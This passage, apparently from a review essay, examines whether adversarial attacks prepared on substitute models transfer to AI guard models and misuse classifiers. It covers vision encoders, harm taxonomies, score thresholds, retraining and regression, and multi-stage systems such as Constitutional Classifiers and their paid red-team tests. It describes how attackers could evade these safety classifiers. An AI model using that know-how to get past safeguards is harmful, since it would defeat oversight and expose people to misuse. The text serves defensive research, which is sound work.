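The attack also wasn't designed to transfer. Shi and colleagues call low transfer desirable, because an attacker who runs a competing service wouldn't want the pictures to disrupt his own guard model. An attacker who wanted transfer would prepare the pictures differently, so the figures don't set an upper limit on transfer.

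The researchers attribute the low transfer to the guards' different vision encoders. This is plausible, since their attack works partly by moving a picture's vectors within one encoder, and *Revisiting CroPA* found better transfer between similar encoders. But they don't test this explanation. The guards also differ in their language models, training data and harm categories, any of which could have contributed. A proper test would compare two guards that share only their encoder, and then two that differ only in their encoders.

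Two of the guards in the study, LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, come from the same source, and the researchers describe their architectures as similar, though they build on different base models. Attacks between them also transferred at most 3.7% of the time. A similar overall design was therefore not enough for this attack to transfer, which gives a little support to the encoder explanation.

The study also gives no base rate for transfer between two copies of one guard model. If attacks rarely transferred there either, the low figures would reflect how narrowly the attack fits one set of weights more than any difference in architecture. The experiments on vision-language models make this a real possibility.

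A developer can also deliberately break the second premise by altering a picture before the guard model receives it. Malik and colleagues applied strong random changes, unknown to the attacker, to incoming pictures. This raised the performance of ordinary models under attack from near zero to about the level of models specially trained to resist attacks. In the guard-model study, milder, routine processing did much less, lowering the white-box attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%. The two tests involved different tasks and attacks, so they don't show how well strong random changes would protect a guard model, but a developer can't rely on ordinary image compression to stop these attacks.

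### Pushing representations apart

If shared representations cause attacks to transfer, a developer could try to make a model's representations unlike those of other models without changing its architecture. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tried this on five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They added a small set of weights to each model and trained them to lower the CKA between its representations of harmful requests and those of another model, the anchor. Other objectives steer the model towards refusing harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones much as they were.

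They tested the result with 2,000 text attacks prepared on 20 models. Success against Mistral-7B fell from 36% to 1.1%. (The 36% includes 100 attacks prepared on Mistral itself, and without them it is about 34%.) Most of the evidence comes from that one model, because attacks on each of the other four had succeeded less than 5% of the time even before the defence. For Llama-3, one of the paper's tables shows success before human checking falling from 2.5% to 1.1%, while another shows it rising from 2.5% to 2.9%.

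The more important question is whether the change in representations caused the drop. To find out, Wertheizer and colleagues varied the strength of the objective that pushes Mistral's representations away from the anchor's, and left the rest of the training alone:

| Strength of the push | Success of attacks from other models | CKA with the anchor on harmful requests | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
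|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.58 | +32.4 points |
| Weak | 0.0% | 0.54 | +76.4 points |
| Chosen setting | 1.1% | 0.28 | +4.1 points |
| Strong | 0.5% | 0.20 | +49.0 points |

Even without the push, the other objectives were enough to stop the attacks from transferring, although CKA with the anchor was then about twice as high as in the chosen setting. The push did affect how many harmless requests the model refused, but that number rose and fell with no clear pattern as the push grew stronger. These figures suggest that training the model to refuse blocked the attacks and that a well-chosen push helped to limit the damage to ordinary use, although the researchers regard the push as the core of the defence. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that different representations by themselves reduce transfer.

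The paper's comparisons between undefended models are also mixed. Within a family of related models, attacks transferred better between models with higher CKA, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.78 before the researchers excluded one model that resisted attacks from other models, although attacks developed on it transferred well. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have somewhat less transfer. Models in the same family often start from the same weights or have similar training data, which could explain both their similarity and the transfer between them.

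The two theories also differ here. According to Gupta and colleagues, text attacks can transfer without aligned representations, as long as the two models respond similarly to the same words. Rotating a model's representations would not protect it, and CKA would not detect the rotation. A defence has to change how the model responds to altered text, and training it to do so will usually change its representations as a side effect.

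How vulnerable the target is seems to matter more than either measure of similarity. Wertheizer and colleagues tested attacks between nearly every pair of 19 language models. Attacks from every model succeeded 60 to 82% of the time against NeuralChat, a model in the Mistral family. Attacks from other models succeeded only 19 to 38% of the time against Mistral itself, even though the two models' representations are almost the same by CKA. Against Llama-3 and Phi-2, at most 1% of the attacks from any model succeeded.

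These tests measured whether language models refuse harmful requests, and a guard model that outputs a verdict could behave differently. The large differences between targets still match the results from commercial image services, where the choice of target explained most of the variation. A developer would learn more about how exposed a guard model is by attacking it directly, at its real threshold, than by measuring how much its representations resemble those of public models.

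## Differences in labels, harm categories and thresholds

Two classifiers that receive the same text and rely on the same features can still disagree if their developers defined harm differently or set different thresholds. Either difference can violate the third premise, that both classifiers answer the same question. These differences have little to do with architecture, but either one can change a measured transfer rate more than a new architecture would.

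### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack requires a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance.

Liu and colleagues tried untargeted and targeted attacks on 100 photographs that all five of their ImageNet networks classified correctly when unaltered. The transfer rates of 61 to 95% reported earlier are for the untargeted attacks. For the targeted attacks, they chose a false label for each photograph that was far in meaning from the true one, such as "sea lion" for a pug. The network used to alter a photograph always gave the false label, but the other networks gave it at most 4% of the time, and larger alterations didn't help. A more elaborate method raised that rate to between 11 and 46%, so targeted attacks can transfer, but much less readily than untargeted ones.

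The networks' decision boundaries may explain this. They lined up well around the photograph of the anemone fish, but further out the networks gave different labels, even the three that shared a ResNet design. An alteration that pushes a picture out of the shared region therefore tends to make every network wrong, but the wrong label depends on the network. Many labels were also out of reach in the two-dimensional slice that the researchers plotted, where no network gave more than 21 of its 1,000 labels.

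Liu and colleagues also sent altered pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service with a quite different set of labels. Most of the untargeted pictures fooled it. The researchers judged by eye that 57% of the targeted pictures prepared on a single network received labels unrelated to the photograph, but only 2% received a label close to the intended one. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*, found that even targeted attacks can transfer between image classifiers with no labels in common. A developer therefore gains little by renaming categories if the classifiers still draw their boundaries in the same places.

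### Two labels, or more than two

If a classifier has two labels, an input can be misclassified in only one way, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Rosenberg and colleagues give a standard formula for attacking malware detectors in which malicious files are labeled +1 and harmless ones −1, so moving a file far enough from one label gives it the other. For a misuse classifier that only separates harmful from harmless, Liu's high untargeted rates are therefore a better guide than the low targeted ones, though they were measured on image classifiers.

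Many guard models also label the kind of harm. If the system blocks every kind, the attacker's job is slightly harder, because the altered request has to avoid every harm category. For example, a request about weapons that the guard model misclassifies as fraud is still blocked.

Some systems let the deployer switch categories off. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes one in which each call to the guard model can specify which categories are active. Suppose a site for crime writers switches off the violence category but keeps the one for weapons. A request about weapons now gets through if the guard model mistakes it for ordinary violence, so it matters which wrong category the model chooses. Such errors may transfer less well than a switch from unsafe to safe. They should still be easier to cause than making an image classifier mistake a pug for a sea lion, since a guard model has perhaps a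 dozen categories and neighbouring ones overlap.

A severity scale can also affect whether an attack succeeds. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba that label content safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial content is treated as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. An alteration that changes a request's label from unsafe to controversial therefore fails in strict mode but succeeds against the same model in loose mode.

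### What counts as harm

Developers have not agreed on a list of harms. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, which describes a guard model from NVIDIA, write that each dataset and guard model defines its own labels. Their taxonomy has thirteen core categories and a set of finer ones, including one for economic harm that they added themselves. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, which NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* lists, and Qwen3Guard has nine. The table compares the last two on a few kinds of content:

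| Kind of content | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking or theft | Non-Violent Crimes | Non-violent Illegal Acts |
| Copied creative work | Intellectual Property | Copyright Violation |
| Insults and offensive language in general | No category | Unethical Acts |
| Specialised medical, legal or financial advice | Specialized Advice | No category |
| Attempts to override the model's instructions | No general category | Jailbreak (requests only) |

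Insults are the clearest example of how guard models' harm categories differ. Llama Guard 4 has a category for hate but not for rudeness. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full wording for the older Llama Guard 2, which defines hate as content directed at people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. An insult to somebody's intelligence would normally fall outside that definition. Qwen3Guard's policy, however, explicitly includes insults and offensive language. NVIDIA documents another guard model that can return "Profanity" as a violated category.

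On English prompts from RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text, the Qwen Team measured an F1 score of 92.1 for the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode and 37.6 for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 scored 97 or more on two sets of plainly harmful requests, so most of the gap on RTP-LX probably comes from differences in what the classifiers' policies count as harmful, rather than from a general weakness in Llama Guard 4.

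Meta's rules and Qwen3Guard's categories each cover some content that the other set does not, so neither model is just a stricter version of the other. For example, a competent answer to a question about a drug dose could violate Meta's rule on specialised advice but fits none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories.

*Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes classifiers for Polish, argues that such differences should not be overstated. As is common, its evaluation runs each guard model with its own taxonomy and compares only the safe and unsafe verdicts. This is reasonable for an average over many kinds of harm, because most taxonomies cover violence, crime and sexual content, but it works badly when the test set is mainly content that one taxonomy leaves out.

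Policies also differ in how strict they are about the same harm. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard, another public guard model, agreed well with the labels of one test set but was much too strict by the labels of another. The disagreements were larger for requests than for answers. The team suggests that some policies allow a borderline request and rely on the main model to answer it safely, while others block it. If so, an attacker's substitute may be worse at predicting the decisions of a classifier that screens requests than those of one that screens answers.

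### One architecture, different questions

A developer can change what a guard model flags without touching its architecture. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, fine-tuned one version of a three-billion-parameter model on public safety data and another on the same data plus synthetic examples that separate closely related harms. They then tested both on a new set of harm categories:

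| Training data | Violations caught | Flagged items that were real violations |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | 46.0% | 90.8% |
| Public and synthetic data | 95.0% | 75.9% |

The two versions had the same architecture and starting weights, yet they disagreed on at least 49% of the violations. The same language models generated both the test items and the synthetic training data, which probably makes the second version look better than it is. The experiment measured disagreement on ordinary items, not the transfer of attacks, but it does show that a classifier can be a poor stand-in for one that differs only in its training data.

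Shieldstral receives its policy as a yes/no question along with the content. In one of its developers' test pairs, a text about a kidnapping should get the answer "no" when the question is about physical violence. The same weights therefore act as a different classifier for each question. Singh and colleagues' model also accepts a custom policy written in ordinary language. An attacker could download either model and still prepare his input against a different policy from the defender's.

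Architecture does matter here in one respect. *Bielik Guard* points out that a generative guard model, unlike a classifier with a fixed set of outputs, can read a new taxonomy in its prompt. Its developer can therefore change the policy without retraining.

None of these studies measured how much a private policy reduces transfer. The protection is probably small for harms that nearly every policy covers, such as instructions for making weapons, and larger near the edges of a category. Publishing the training data may weaken this protection. Singh and colleagues released much of theirs, and warn that such data can help adversaries find the category boundaries.

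### Toxicity classifiers and Llama Guard 2

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, the study of Llama Guard 2 mentioned earlier, trained one BERT and one RoBERTa classifier on each of two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments written by people and labelled for toxicity, broadly defined to include rudeness. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. The study attacked all four classifiers with full knowledge of them, using 7,400 texts per classifier. It then tested the altered texts on Llama Guard 2, which none of the attacks had used.

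The table shows how often an altered text that had fooled the substitute also turned a correct verdict from Llama Guard 2 into a wrong one:

| Substitute | Jigsaw, all texts | Jigsaw, toxic texts | ToxiGen, all texts | ToxiGen, toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.1% | 26.3% | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa | 1.8% | 18.9% | 8.3% | 30.8% |

The figures for all texts count an attack as successful if Llama Guard 2 either misses a toxic text or flags a harmless one, but only a miss helps somebody trying to get toxic material through. More than nine in ten of the sampled Jigsaw comments were harmless, so the rates of 1.8 and 3.1% are very poor measures of evasion.

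The Jigsaw transfer rates for toxic texts appear to be based on very few comments. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of Jigsaw's unaltered toxic comments, because its policy doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. The transfer rates are higher than 6.5%, so they must be shares of the comments it had recognised. That would be about 38 of the 583 toxic comments in the sample, and a rate of 26.3% would mean that the attack reversed at most ten verdicts.

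The low transfer rate does not hinder an attacker, because Llama Guard 2 would pass about 93 out of 100 toxic Jigsaw comments without any alteration, and the attack would get only one or two more through. A classifier that flagged nothing would offer no protection, yet its transfer rate by this measure would be zero or undefined.

ToxiGen suits Llama Guard 2 better, since the model has a category for hate. An attack prepared on much smaller models eliminated 31 to 42% of its correct verdicts on toxic texts, which is a substantial loss. The paper's appendix describes the ToxiGen result as "partial but non-trivial", which is more accurate than the main text's description of the overall transfer as "negligible".

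A white-box attack on Llama Guard 2, made with full knowledge of the model, succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, or 80.5%. The researchers contrast this with the transfer rate of 8 to 15% and conclude that the vulnerability is specific to the model. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Llama Guard 2 classified only about 69% of unaltered ToxiGen texts correctly, which would be about 1,380 of the 2,000. The 1,609 successes must therefore include texts it had already misclassified. If every such text counted as a success, the attack reversed about 72% of the correct verdicts. A white-box attacker still does much better than one working from a substitute model, but the gap is smaller than the reported rates suggest.

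### Dataset or architecture?

The researchers argue that transfer was "dataset-dependent, not architecture-dependent". The dependence on dataset is well supported, since transfer was higher on ToxiGen with both substitutes and by both ways of counting. But the datasets differ in their authors, their definition of toxicity and their share of toxic texts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of labels.

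The second half doesn't follow from the experiment, because the choice of substitute did matter. On toxic ToxiGen texts, the attacks prepared on BERT did 11 points better than those prepared on RoBERTa. Changing the dataset made a difference that was not much larger, 12 points with RoBERTa and 16 with BERT.

This gap doesn't prove that architecture was responsible either. BERT and RoBERTa are both 12-layer transformers with 12 attention heads per layer, and they differ mostly in pretraining. The attack method was built around a BERT model, so the researchers say their results may understate RoBERTa's vulnerability. They trained each substitute only once and report no base transfer rate, so chance could also account for some of the gap.

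The study's main limitation is that it had a single target. Comparing substitutes against that target can't show a developer whether a different target architecture would have let fewer attacks through. That would require testing several guard models with different architectures, all trained on the same labels.

The effect of labels would be easier to isolate. According to Meta, users can rewrite the category descriptions in Llama Guard 2's prompt. Researchers could add a category for insults, check that the model now recognises more of Jigsaw's toxic comments, and run the same altered texts again. The architecture and weights would stay fixed, so any change in transfer would come from the changed policy. Researchers could also leave out items that a target misses even when they are unaltered, as McFadden and colleagues did with malware. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested five guard models only on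 examples that all five had flagged unaltered, and still found that attacks succeeded much less often in the most severe harm categories.

### The same model at another threshold

A guard model that answers in words can still have a threshold. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the probability of the model's first token is the "unsafe" score, which the developer compares with a threshold. Shieldstral's score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", with a default threshold of 0.5.

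Moving the threshold changes the transfer rate even if every score stays the same. Suppose an attacker has altered six harmful requests, all of which now fool his substitute. The target gives them these invented scores:

| Request | Score before alteration | Score after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.20 |

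The target flags every request that scores at or above its threshold. Three possible thresholds give quite different results:

| Threshold | Flagged before | Flagged after | Correct verdicts lost | Altered requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 4 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 2 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

At a threshold of 0.85, the attack reverses no correct verdicts, but four of the six requests still get through, as many as at 0.50. The target doesn't flag those four at 0.85 even without the attack, so counting only reversed verdicts makes it look perfectly robust. The Llama Guard 2 result on Jigsaw has the same problem, caused there by a narrow policy rather than a lenient threshold. The last column avoids this problem but includes requests that would have passed without the attack, so a study needs to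 report both counts.

If the attacker stops altering a request as soon as the substitute passes it, a stricter threshold on the substitute makes him alter the request more, which will probably also lower its score on the target.

The choice of threshold can change many of a guard model's verdicts. Switching the largest Qwen3Guard model from strict to loose mode lowered its F1 score from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, a test set with strict labels, and raised it from 68.8 to 81.3 on OpenAI's more permissive moderation set. These scores are for unaltered text, but a switch that reverses so many ordinary verdicts will also change which altered requests pass. *OpenGuardrails* replaces the two modes with a continuous threshold that the deployer can set for each request, so an attacker who knows the model exactly may still not know how far to lower the score.

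Researchers who compare two architectures at their default thresholds may credit one with protection that comes from a stricter threshold. Demontis and colleagues avoided this in their Android experiment by setting every detector to the same false-alarm rate. Researchers comparing guard models should measure that rate on the same harmless traffic and under the same written policy, since a false alarm under one policy can be a correct detection under another.

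## Retraining and model updates

An attacker who prepares an input on last month's version of a misuse classifier, or on a similar model, relies on the fourth premise, that the target has not changed in the relevant way since. How safe that assumption is depends on the kind of update the developer has made.

### Four kinds of update

Suppose the attacker's substitute is an exact copy of the old version, so that its gradient alignment with the target is 1 until the update. The linear account gives a rough prediction for each kind of change:

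- *Further training on the same data* starts from the current weights. Alignment should fall gradually as training goes on, and a short run should leave most of it.
- *Added data* has a similar effect if the developer continues from the current weights. If he goes back to the base model and trains on the old and new data together, alignment may drop at once to the level of two separately trained copies.
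- *Training on newly found attacks* adds examples that the classifier currently gets wrong. The target should become less sensitive in the directions those attacks use, which lowers its alignment with substitutes that produce them. Its sensitivity in other directions may hardly change.
- *Replacing the base model* changes the pretraining and often the tokenizer, so alignment should usually fall furthest. Some may remain, because two base models trained on similar text can share fragile features.

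Going back to the base model matters because separate training runs make errors on different examples even when their average error rates are similar (*Positive-Congruent Training*, 2020).

None of the studies below measured gradient alignment between versions of a guard model, so these remain predictions. Even measuring it would not show how many attacks still work, because the length of the target's gradient can also change in all four cases, and the proven lower bound on transfer loosens when the loss surface is rough.

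### Closely related vision-language models

Schaeffer and colleagues came close to testing the first two kinds of update. They prepared an attack image on a vision-language model after one pass through its training data, then showed it to later versions of the same model. Another language model scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The score was about 87.5% on the attacked version and about 40% after two more passes, compared with about 30% without the attack. About a sixth of the attack's effect above the baseline therefore remained. The image worked better on versions with only a quarter or half a pass of extra training.

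The attack partly transferred to three models that started from the same weights as the attacked model and were trained on the same data plus one or two further datasets. It raised the score on these models from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, between a third and about three fifths of its original effect. It did not transfer at all between the two models described earlier, which differed in their training procedure.

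The first result fits the prediction of a gradual decline. The second is more surprising, because more of the attack still worked after training on new data than after two more passes through the old data. The baselines differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the amount of new data is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Similarly, in the Android malware experiments, a one-year gap in training data did not reduce the query-free attacker's success.

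This evidence is only indirect for text classifiers. A text attack would probably keep more of its effect after an update, for two reasons. An update can change the connector that feeds images into a language model, but a guard model still receives the same words unless its tokenizer or template changes. An attack on a guard model also only has to move one score past a threshold, and a sixth of the original effect might be enough for that.

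### Learning from a few attacks

Training on newly found attacks can work very quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six types of attack on language models guarded by Llama Guard 2. They took one successful example of each type, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones, and fine-tuned the guard model on them together with harmless requests. They set the threshold to keep the refusal rate steady.

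The success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by 99.6%, and that of variants the guard model had not seen fell by 93.6%. Most of the benefit depended on the generated examples. Without them, the average success rate across both groups was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all of them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, though Peng and colleagues suspect this is partly because the fine-tuning included ordinary requests from the same collection as the test.

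The update kept the guard model's architecture and base model, so a developer can remove nearly all the transfer of a known type of attack without changing either. But the method needs an attack to learn from, and Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect successful attacks afterwards. This kind of update therefore can't stop a query-free attacker's first success, though it can stop a second. The researchers also fixed the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could look for variants that the update missed.

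*What Victims Take Away* (2026) provides some evidence from less controlled conditions. It studied players who attacked one another's defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). After a successful attack, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time against victims who changed nothing, and less often against those who changed their defences. Players chose whether to change their defences, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

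The linear formula shows how an update can stop known attacks without making the classifier any more robust in general. Take the earlier target, with gradient (3, 4), and the two substitutes A and B, with gradients (4, 3) and (4, −3). Suppose that training on attacks from A changes the target's gradient to (3, −4), which still has length 5. With a budget of 1, the target's loss rises as follows:

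| Model the attacker prepares on | Rise before the update | Rise after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute A | 4.8 | 0 |
| Substitute B | 0 | 4.8 |
| The target itself (white-box) | 5 | 5 |

A developer who tests the new version on attacks from substitute A will find that they all fail. But a white-box attacker still succeeds as often as before, and attacks from substitute B, which used to fail, now almost always succeed. Researchers have measured milder versions of this extreme case.

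### Errors that come back

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) presents a formal model that has to assume every update keeps the protection already achieved. The paper notes that a defence can start failing an old test again even if the developer keeps that test on file.

Researchers call an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The change in accuracy is the share of errors the update fixed minus the share it introduced, so a small improvement can conceal a lot of movement in both directions. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measured this on ordinary text. They began with a BERT classifier and replaced it with various others, including a copy of itself trained from a different random seed. The ranges cover four tasks:

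| New classifier | Inputs newly misclassified |
|---|---|
| Same BERT model, new random seed | 2.3–4.2% |
| Larger BERT model | 2.8–5.9% |
| RoBERTa | 2.0–4.7% |
| ELECTRA | 3.2–5.4% |
| ALBERT | 3.8–10.7% |

On a duplicate-question detection task, the larger BERT model improved accuracy by only 0.35 points but newly misclassified 2.8% of inputs, so it corrected about 3.2%. ALBERT's worst figure comes from a task on which it was simply a weaker classifier, with accuracy 6.3 points lower.

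On two of the four tasks, switching the base model to RoBERTa caused fewer new errors than retraining the old model with a new random seed. Retraining alone would therefore have caused some of the disruption that a developer might attribute to a new architecture.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, found the same pattern under attack. They took seven image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples and tested every replacement of one with another. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, about 2 to 6% of the test images went from safe to vulnerable. In one case, the share of images open to attack fell from 41.6 to 40.7% because 7.2% of images became safe and 6.3% became vulnerable.

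Angioni and colleagues searched for a fresh white-box attack on each classifier, so their figures show that updates create new vulnerabilities but don't measure how often a query-free attacker would exploit one. They also found that preventing one kind of regression can worsen another. Compared with replacing the classifier outright, an existing method for keeping ordinary verdicts stable reduced new errors on unaltered images by 1.6 points on average, but increased the share of newly vulnerable images by 11 points. Their own method, designed to limit both, reduced the newly vulnerable share by only 0.2 points.

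### Known attacks and new ones

A guard model may score well on a test only because it has trained on the same attacks or similar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young compared ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. The best model, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The second best, WildGuard-7B, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. The margin of error on the new prompts is about eight percentage points, far too small to explain either drop.

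These figures mix harmful and harmless prompts, however, and the mix is different in the two sets. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard model that passes almost everything will do better on the public set. The published accuracies make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Guard model | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
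|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | about 90% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | about 22% | 19–27% |

The ranges allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts. The paper's listed sources add up to 100 more prompts than its stated total, but the accuracies fit the stated total. Qwen3Guard's fall is real, whereas the sharp fall in Llama Guard 3 8B's overall accuracy, from 51.1% to 24.8%, came almost entirely from the mix of prompts, since it missed most harmful prompts of both kinds.

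Qwen3Guard may have done worse on the new prompts because it was trained on the public ones, but Young accepts that he cannot prove this. The purpose of the new prompts was also less obvious, which could make them harder for any guard model to classify. Some were deliberately close to the edge of what a policy forbids, where developers disagree about the right label.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, provide a cleaner view because they followed one guard model through six updates. The model belongs to the Chinese company Sangfor, which has used it in production since March 2026. Each update added training data for one new threat, either a new way of disguising harmful requests or a kind of harm that the model had not covered. The table gives F1 scores on each threat:

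| Threat, in order of training | Original model | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Second | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Third | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Fourth | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Fifth | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Sixth | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Five updates aimed at other threats raised the score on the sixth threat by less than 11 points, and the update aimed at that threat raised it by another 28. A developer who tested the fifth version only on the five threats it had trained on would have seen scores of 96 to 99 and could easily have concluded that the model was generally robust.

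The last column shows that the model kept its protection against old threats, at least on average. For each update, Ming and colleagues retrained the base model on all the data kept so far. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that this approach produces many negative flips, which are inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. To guard against this, Ming and colleagues don't release a version if its F1 score on any earlier threat has dropped by more than five points. This check detects a general decline, but it misses new errors that replace old ones, because the score stays the same.

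Automatic updating also depends on detecting the threat. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that trains on prompts it identifies as unusual, and reports that the model typically needed only two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack, with little forgetting. When Ming and colleagues tested the method, it did well on disguised requests but scored only 18.8 on their second threat, a kind of misinformation written in ordinary language. Those inputs did not look unusual, so the method never started an update.

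Training on known attacks can still give some protection against others. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 attack attempts that used methods absent from the training data. The guarded system refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same language model without classifiers. This is a much better test than repeating the training attacks, although the developer chose both sets.

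If many developers train their guard models on the same public attacks, the models may become more alike. Adversarially trained image classifiers were especially vulnerable to attacks prepared on one another, and something similar could happen with guard models. The public model an attacker practices on would then become a better substitute for the target as both improved on the standard tests.

### How often developers retrain

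Little public information appears to exist about how often developers retrain misuse classifiers, but Ming and colleagues give unusually specific figures for Sangfor. Between April and June 2026, the company faced 15 new threats. Its automated system closed 14 of them, and staff took over the other after two failed attempts. An automated update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand, and the company had previously managed three or four updates a month. These times exclude the period before anyone notices a threat and the review before release, so customers may be exposed for considerably longer than a day.

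Anthropic's papers explain more about how the company updates its classifiers than how often. Sharma and colleagues generate the training data from written rules, so developers can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced the base model, using Claude Haiku 3.5 for their earlier classifiers and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the main classifier in a later system. One change to Fable 5's classifiers was announced three weeks after launch and another in August 2026, so an attacker's information can go out of date within weeks, but two updates are too few to establish a schedule.

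How quickly a developer must respond to a new attack depends on the harm it could enable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) argues that a response time of one month is too slow if a newly discovered attack would let someone cause large-scale harm within days. A month may be acceptable if a novice would need several months of help from the model. If retraining takes too long, or no classifier can stop the attack, the developer can still restrict access to the main model.

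## Guard systems with several classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both put several safeguards around their most capable models, so an altered request that fools one classifier may still face another safeguard. The fifth premise, that passing one classifier is enough, is then false. How much the extra safeguards help depends largely on how often they miss the same requests.

Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers explain how such a system works and how it changed between 2025 and 2026.

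### Training data from written rules

Sharma and colleagues begin with a constitution, a set of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the classifiers should block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The rules about allowed content reduce false alarms because the classifiers also learn from harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

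The developers turn the constitution into training data in four steps:

1. A language model with no safety training writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another language model filters out any refusals.
3. Automatic rewording multiplies the examples, and a language model adds simulated attacks.
4. The developers fine-tune the classifiers on the result, mixed with ordinary harmless text.

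Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, as did classifiers trained on more data. Young found that larger models did worse in two families of public guard models. Training may explain the difference, since Sharma and colleagues used the same amount of data for all five sizes they compared.

### Reading the answer as well as the request

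In the 2025 system, which had separate classifiers for the request and the answer, a single score above the threshold ends the answer for good. The developers therefore trained the output classifier partly on the highest score so far:

*pₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)*,

where *s₁* to *sₜ* are the scores after each token. To get through, a harmful answer has to stay below the threshold at every token. In a test on about 10,000 answers to attack prompts, the system blocked 96.7%, though in 1.17% of cases it stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

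This output classifier received only the answer, and some answers look harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then checks each new part of the answer in the context of the whole exchange. Their existing input classifier did this well without any special training, so any gain in robustness came from giving the classifier more text, not from a new architecture. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, because a larger model now read the answers too.

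### A cheap check before an expensive one

Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages to use less compute. A smaller classifier reads all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which makes the decision. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms, since the larger classifier checks each flagged exchange again. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

Their final system uses an activation probe as the first stage. As the guarded model processes a text, each of its layers produces a representation of each token, and the probe calculates a score from these:

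*pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b)*.

*ψₜ* combines the representations at token *t* from all layers. *w* and *b* are learned parameters, and *σ* converts the result into a probability. Training averages scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token is unlikely to trigger the probe.

The guarded model has to compute these representations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations.

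In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision on those exchanges uses both scores:

*z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)*,

where each *z* is a score before its conversion into a probability.

### What paid attackers found

Sharma and colleagues tested an early prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal attack, meaning one method that works on most or all questions in a field. They gave the participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported attacks got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

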